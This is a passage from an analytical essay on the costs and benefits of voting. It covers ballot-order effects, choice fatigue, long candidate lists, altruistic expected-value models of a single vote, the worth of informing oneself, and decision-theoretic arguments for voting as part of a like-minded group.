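The slips were more common in precincts with many poor or badly educated voters, a finding repeated in the published version (Shue and Luttmer 2009). The Democratic front-runner, Cruz Bustamante, lost a 63% larger share of his votes to each neighbour on the ballot than the Republican Arnold Schwarzenegger did. If the two had tied at 47% each, the slips would have put Schwarzenegger ahead by 0.06% of the vote, a larger share than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, in 2000.

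The voters who made these slips had already chosen someone else, so the slips reflect the effort of reading and marking a ballot, which is part of the direct cost. For a voter whose PB is 0.06 pence, checking the ballot is worth about a fifth of a second of her time. Yet nearly everyone found the right name among 135, so either checking takes almost no effort or people care about marking the ballot correctly for reasons other than changing the result.

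### Running out of patience

The effort of choosing at the end of a long ballot is closer to a pure decision cost. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, studied voters who faced the same contest at different places on the ballot because some areas had more local issues to vote on. The contest is equally important wherever it appears, so if people vote differently when it appears lower down, that suggests the earlier decisions have tired them or used up their patience.

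Voters who had made more decisions beforehand were more likely to leave a contest blank. They also relied more on shortcuts, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without the fatigue from earlier decisions, abstentions would have been 8% lower and that 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot adds 1.3 percentage points to the "no" vote and 0.7 points to the share of blanks.

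Each additional decision makes the next one only slightly more burdensome. Most people keep voting, and some of those who tire vote "no" instead of leaving the item blank.

Local elections in California show where voters give less thought to their choices. A lottery sets the order of the names, and Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, analysed more than 23,000 contests between 1996 and 2023. Candidates listed first gained 1.5 percentage points on average. The gain was close to zero in elections for mayor but reached about four points for offices such as school superintendent. In contests with five or more candidates, the last candidate listed also gained about half as much as the first.

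Firoozi and Carney conclude that voters pay attention where it brings the largest benefit for the least effort. Their results fit this, but their evidence on benefits is hard to separate from their evidence on effort. They find smaller bonuses for offices that people search for more often online, and treat searches as a sign that the office matters to voters. Those offices also get more news coverage, so voters may know the candidates without making any effort.

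### Too many candidates

Experimenters can directly change the number of candidates on a list. In Cunow (2014), *Vote Choice in Complex Electoral Environments*, interviewers in São Paulo showed 1,200 adults profiles of two, three, six or twelve invented candidates and asked which one they would vote for, if any. The figures below follow from the thesis's statistical results and combine ballots with and without party labels.

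| Candidates on the ballot | Chose nobody |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 34% |
| 12 | 41% |

Respondents had to finish the questionnaire whatever they answered, so choosing nobody saved them little time. Party labels reduced abstention overall but didn't significantly weaken the effect of a longer list.

In a second experiment, about 4,000 Brazilians voted online and could click to read the candidates' policies. With three candidates, 37% never clicked, and with twelve, nearly half never did. One click opened every candidate's policies, so the extra effort with a longer list was in reading and comparing them, and some people evidently avoided it by never clicking. After voting, each person chose again between the candidate they had voted for and one other from the same list. Few switched when the list had three names, but almost 20% did when it had twelve. Someone who had voted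 at random would switch about half the time with either list, so the longer list made people's choices worse but not random. Cunow, Desposato and colleagues also conclude in *Less is more* that people with many options learn less and make more mistakes.

Voters in real elections also skip contests more often when they are crowded. *Too many choices at the ballot box has an unexpected effect* (Dolan, 2024) describes research by the political scientist Spencer Goidel on Louisiana, where candidates from all parties compete in one congressional contest on the day of the presidential election. Among people who turned out, the estimated chance of leaving the congressional contest blank rose from 2.9% to 19.1% as the field grew to twelve candidates.

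But Goidel later found the opposite in an experiment. Goidel and Armstrong (2025), in *Choice Overload in Crowded Primary Elections*, gave 2,000 Americans shorter or longer lists of primary candidates. As predicted, people with longer lists spent less time on each profile, favoured names in the first half of the ballot and felt more overwhelmed. They also abstained less, although Goidel and Armstrong had predicted that they would abstain more.

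One explanation is that a longer list raises the benefit of choosing as well as the effort. With twelve candidates, a voter is more likely to find one she likes, which may outweigh the extra effort. Abstention therefore doesn't reliably measure mental cost in these experiments. Time spent on each profile and feeling overwhelmed are better evidence that long lists are demanding, and people seem to respond by doing less work per candidate. A harder task doesn't necessarily make people think more. *Voter Information Search and Ranked Choice Voting* (2023), a survey experiment in the United States, found that people who had to rank the candidates put in no more mental effort than people who chose only one.

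### From a blank contest to an empty polling booth

Voters can avoid a hard decision by leaving that contest blank, which is much easier than staying at home. A Californian who dreads thirty propositions can vote for governor, ignore the rest and still have the satisfaction of having voted. A long ballot would keep her at home only if she foresaw the effort and felt that she had to complete every line. Studies of people in the booth can't show how many would-be voters feel that way, and the survey experiments don't involve a trip to the polls.

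Results from Brazil's municipal elections come closer to showing how the number of candidates affects turnout. Cunow compared more than 5,000 municipalities over four elections from 2000 to 2012 and found that a smaller share of registered voters cast a valid vote for the local council where more candidates stood. *Too much of a good thing?* (Cunow, Desposato and colleagues, 2024) reports lower participation even with three candidates than with two, a difference that the São Paulo experiment didn't show. Andrew Janusz, one of the researchers, suggested to the University of Florida (2023) that Americans who face a long list of unfamiliar primary candidates may wait and see instead of taking part.

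However, the Brazilian measure counts people as not participating whether they stay home or cast a blank vote. Voting is compulsory for most Brazilian adults, and the voting machines have a button for a blank vote, so many of those who found the long list too hard to choose from may still have gone to the polls.

Voting was voluntary in Chile when a reform introduced larger districts and longer ballots for the legislature. Chileans elect their president on the same day, so the two ballots can be compared. *More Options, but Less Willing to Cast a Valid Vote* (2024) reports that invalid votes rose in legislative elections compared with presidential ones, and rose most in the districts with the most seats. It attributes this to the mental burden of the longer ballot, partly on the basis of a survey experiment. But the people who cast those invalid votes had still gone to the polls, perhaps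 to choose a president, and nobody can tell from their ballots how many would have stayed at home if they had only been electing a legislature.

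## Voters who care about others and the value of an hour's thought

The British voter had to value her party's victory at £83 million before a £5 trip to the polls was worthwhile. Nobody gains that much personally from an election, but divided among Britain's nearly 70 million people it is only about £1.20 each. If she cares about strangers as much as about herself, and thinks her party's victory would leave the average person £2 better off, voting is worthwhile for her even if she feels no duty to vote.

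### A benefit that grows with the population

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, build a model on this idea. They write the benefit as

B = own benefit + α × N × average benefit per person

where N is the population and α is the weight a voter gives to a stranger's gain compared with her own. A selfish person has an α of zero.

P falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, n, as Good and Mayer showed. Edlin and colleagues write it as K/n and take K to be about 10 in a close election. In a large electorate the voter's own benefit hardly counts, so

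PB ≈ K × α × (N/n) × average benefit per person

If a third of the population votes, the ratio of population to voters, N/n, is 3 in both a town and a country. Doubling both N and n halves P, the chance that one vote decides the election, but it also doubles the number of people who stand to gain, so a vote is worth as much as before.

In their example, each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, a third of the population votes, and the better candidate's victory is worth $10 to each citizen. One vote for the better candidate then brings the population an expected $250, regardless of the population's size. Someone who gives strangers' gains a tenth of the weight of her own would value that benefit at $25.

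Edlin and colleagues say Dowding rejected this solution because he thought P could be as low as 10⁻⁹⁰, a figure that comes from treating votes as tosses of a slightly biased coin. They consider 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million more reasonable for a US presidential election.

Turnout also doesn't collapse in the model. If fewer people vote, n falls while N stays the same, so each remaining vote is worth more. In the model's calculations, turnout stays between 20% and 80% as the importance of the election varies a hundredfold.

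Whether real voters think this way is harder to establish. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups such as pensioners and the disabled, while only 25% thought it was a good way to get them for themselves and their families. But people can easily give generous answers in a survey, and Edlin and colleagues accept that psychological explanations, such as the publicity around important elections, could account for turnout just as well.

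### Barnett's two conditions

Barnett (2020) gives a simpler argument in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. Two conditions are together enough to make voting worthwhile for someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

- **Stakes:** electing the better candidate benefits the average citizen by more than twice what it costs one person to vote.
- **Chances:** the probability that a vote makes or breaks a tie is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens.

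A coin toss settles ties, so a vote that makes or breaks a tie changes the winner only half the time. P is therefore at least 1/(2N). The total benefit is N times the average benefit, so PB is at least half the average benefit, which is more than the cost of voting. Ord also treats a chance of roughly one divided by the number of voters as the point at which voting becomes worthwhile for the community as a whole.

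The stakes condition looks easy to meet. US federal revenue is about $10,000 per citizen a year, and Barnett points out that if one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the difference is $500 per citizen. The 5% is a guess, but if voting costs $10, the condition requires a gain of only $20 per citizen, or 0.2% of one year's revenue. The condition can still fail if one candidate's policies would help the countryside about as much as the other's would help the towns, because choosing either would then bring little net benefit.

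Whether the chances condition is met depends on where a person votes. Barnett's proof assumes that upsets are usually narrow, which seems safe, since the favourite lost by more than ten points in only one of the 12 upsets Barnett found in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. But the proof also assumes that the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning, and in many places the underdog has much less. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, cite a forecast that gave a voter in Washington, DC a 1 in 240 trillion chance of deciding the 2020 presidential election.

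Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, dispute another step, the assumption that a tie is at least as likely as any particular losing vote share for the favourite. Suppose a candidate is heading for 52% of the vote, but a terrorist attack just before polling day would reduce that to 48%. A result near 50% may then be less likely than one near 48%. They argue that such cases are realistic, because polls sometimes miss a whole group of voters and late events sometimes sway many people at once.

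They are right that the assumption can fail, but the chances condition often still holds. If the forecasts with and without the attack each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance of a tie is still about 5/N. It drops below 1/N only when the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points, and few forecasts are that precise.

### What better judgement is worth

All of this assumes that the voter picks the better candidate. Let q be the chance that she does. Tullock's accuracy term, A, is then 2q − 1, so her vote is worth

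(2q − 1) × P × total benefit

P here is still the chance that her vote changes the winner, not the chance that it makes or breaks a tie.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 1 in 60 million and the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 330 million people. The total benefit of that victory is $33 billion.

| Chance of picking the better candidate | Value of the vote to everyone | Value to the voter alone |
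|---|---|---|
| 45% | −$55 | less than nothing |
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 55% | $55 | 0.00002 cents |
| 65% | $165 | 0.00005 cents |
| 100% | $550 | 0.0002 cents |

If thinking raises q from 55% to 65%, the improvement is worth $110 to the population and about 0.00003 cents to the voter herself. If the thinking takes her an hour, and her time is worth $10 an hour, it is worthwhile only if she cares enough about others. Giving strangers a tenth of the weight she gives herself is just enough, because she would then value the improvement at $11. Edlin and colleagues say that gathering information in a large election is likewise rational only to the extent that voters aren't selfish.

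But nobody knows how much an hour of thought raises q. In the example used for Martinelli's model, being right 60% of the time took ten hours of work, and each further gain took more work than the last. At that rate, going from 55% to 65% would take 20 hours and cost $200, more than it is worth. The public-spirited voter should stop after about three hours, when she is right 55.5% of the time. That is far longer than the four tenths of a second that Martinelli's self-interested voters spent, but it still leaves her far from well informed.

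Unlike a self-interested voter, she also has a good reason to estimate P. *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts P at around 1 in 10 million in the American states that could decide a reasonably close presidential election, where about a fifth of the country lives, and effectively at zero in safe states such as California. The ten-point improvement is worth $660 at 1 in 10 million, but it was worth less than a hundredth of a cent in Washington in 2020.

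Suppose a voter who would be right 65% of the time thinks there is a 20% chance that her state is competitive. An hour of research and an hour voting would cost her $20. Her vote is worth $990 to the population if the state is competitive and nothing otherwise. Without checking whether it is, she should do the research and vote. She could check by looking at opinion polls for a minute, which would have an 80% chance of saving her the $20. Checking is therefore worth $16, or more than an hour and a half of her time.

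The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, a post about the 2012 presidential election, uses the same formula. With 55% confidence, a P of 1 in 100 million and a total benefit of $100 billion, a vote is worth $100. With the author's own estimates of 70% confidence, 1 in 5 million and $700 billion, it is worth $56,000. The author lived in California, and a commenter pointed to a later estimate of 1 in a billion for that state in 2008. That estimate would reduce the $56,000 to $280.

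### Is q better than one half?

The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that most voters can tell which candidate is better, and explains why in *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020). "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Brennan argues that party loyalty comes from historical accident rather than evidence, so most voters should think themselves as likely to do harm as good. If a vote for the better party is like giving $5,000 to charity, a mistaken vote is like stealing that amount from charity.

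Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman made this objection in a 2023 reply to Barnett and other defenders of voting. In Liron and Enoch's summary, a voter who is less sure of changing the result for the better should also be less sure that voting is worthwhile, because its expected value may be negative. In the table, the expected value is negative whenever q is below 50%.

Freiman also thinks that defenders of voting underestimate the effort it takes. Econlib's *Freiman* (2019) reprints a passage comparing an election with the SAT, an American college entrance test that takes a few hours to sit but much longer to prepare for. Similarly, voting may take only an hour, but voting with care takes a lot of work beforehand.

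Barnett sets the problem aside. He says we may assume that a person is well informed when we ask whether voting is rational given the beliefs she ought to have. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of P, but it assumes that she has already made the mental effort that is in dispute.

Chappell answers Brennan more directly in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), arguing that a voter needs good reason to think that one candidate is better and that the race is close, but not precise figures for P or for the difference between the candidates. A simple rule, such as opposing a candidate who undermines democratic institutions, may be enough to judge which candidate is better. Her candidate might turn out worse than expected for reasons she hasn't considered, but is equally likely to turn out better, so these unknowns cancel out.

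A commenter on Chappell's post replied that electing a good president may bring on a bad one, if American politics swings back after every victory. Chappell agreed that such a pattern would reduce the value of voting, but saw little reason to expect the reaction to cancel the whole benefit, since some reforms, such as broad social services, tend to last.

A voter in a close race might also doubt her own opinion, since about half the electorate disagrees with her. 80,000 Hours replies that she needn't treat the others as equally good judges. In one 2014 survey, only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, so a person who looks up basic facts has an advantage.

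This is a good reason not to defer to the average voter, but knowing more than people who are guessing doesn't guarantee a q much above one half. In the formula, q is the voter's true chance of being right, which may differ from her confidence. A partisan who feels 75% sure but is right half the time will value her vote at $275 when it is worth nothing. An hour of reading that only makes her surer of what she already believed doesn't raise q.

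Brennan's objection is weaker against thinking than against voting. In the formula, raising a voter's accuracy by ten percentage points is worth $110 whether she starts at 50% or at 80%. So a voter with no idea which candidate is better has a worthless vote, but she has as much to gain from an hour's thought as anyone, provided that thinking helps. If it doesn't, she should stay at home. Nobody has measured how much thinking helps with the question that matters here, whether one candidate would leave the whole population better off.

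### What else the hour could do

A public-spirited voter who spends an hour deciding how to vote gives up the good she could otherwise do with it. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman suggests that instead of spending a few hours researching and casting a vote, someone could work overtime and give $50 to the Seva Foundation, which he says is enough to prevent one person from going blind. Freiman (2025) gives a starker case in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, in which a patient would die if a heart surgeon who operates for free took time off to study the candidates and vote.

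The comparison depends on how much more good a dollar does at a good charity than in the US government's budget. One commenter on the 2012 post thought it does at least ten times as much good as a well-spent government dollar, but doubted that the ratio was above a thousand. At ten times, donating an hour's pay of $10 does $100 worth of good, slightly less than the $110 from ten points of accuracy. At a hundred times, the donation does $1,000 worth, so the voter does more good by working and donating her pay than by thinking about her vote, unless P is much higher in her state.

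Chappell points out that most people wouldn't donate the extra money. If they would otherwise spend the hour watching television, others lose nothing when they spend it on their vote. Brennan and Freiman accept that the opportunity cost of voting isn't always high. Freiman's argument is therefore strongest for the few people who would earn and donate the money instead.

### Deciding for everyone who thinks alike

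The last argument for voting relies on a larger P. Yudkowsky, in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, imagines a regional election like the last one, in which Kodos beat Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. A voter must decide whether to spend an hour researching the candidates and another hour driving to the polls. Her vote alone almost certainly won't matter, but many similar people are making the same decision for similar reasons, so her choice probably matches theirs. Under what Yudkowsky calls logical decision theory, she should choose as though she were deciding for all of them.

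She then has to count the costs of everyone who reasons as she does, as well as their effect on the result. If there are 1,000 of them, their research and driving take 2,000 hours, or $20,000 at $10 an hour. Their votes for Kang could overturn a margin of 613, but a group of 500 could not, and its 1,000 hours would be wasted.

A self-interested voter has much more reason to vote if she decides as part of a group. The British voter's PB was only 0.06 pence when she decided alone. If m people with the same interests decide together, their chance of changing the result is roughly m times as large, as long as it remains small. Voting costs each member £5, and each benefits if the group succeeds, so voting is worthwhile once the group has more than about 8,300 members. If an hour of research costs £10 and raises everyone's accuracy by ten percentage points, it is worthwhile only in a group of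 more than about 83,000.

For a voter who already counts everyone's benefit equally, the size of the group makes almost no difference, because ten thousand similar voters have ten thousand times the chance of changing the result but also put in ten thousand times the effort.

Nobody knows how to determine m. Yudkowsky lists this as an open question and suggests that the group deciding whether to vote may be larger than the group choosing a candidate on the same basis. Few people have heard of logical decision theory, so those who vote because of it may be too few to matter. But the theory may only remove an obstacle to reasoning that many people already follow. A voter who takes the argument seriously must also estimate m, which seems at least as hard as estimating P.

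A causal decision theorist rejects the whole calculation. On that view, as Yudkowsky describes it, a person should imagine the world just before her choice, change only the choice, and see what follows. If she votes, the result is one more vote and the time and effort of casting it. Other people's decisions may resemble hers, but she doesn't cause them, so the other 999 would act the same way whether or not she voted.

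Yudkowsky objects that in an election decided by three votes, this reasoning implies that no individual vote had any effect, which makes the result hard to explain. The causal theorist can answer that a group may change a result even when no member could have changed it alone. Freiman replies similarly to people who ask what would happen if nobody voted, arguing that it would be bad if nobody filled cavities, but that this doesn't oblige any particular person to become a dentist.

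Evidential decision theory, under which a person chooses the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken, gives the argument only limited support. Her decision to vote would be welcome evidence that similar people will vote too, but Yudkowsky thinks she already has much of that information. If she knows how many people like her voted last time, and a friend has told her this morning that he has voted, her own choice adds little to what she can predict about the others.
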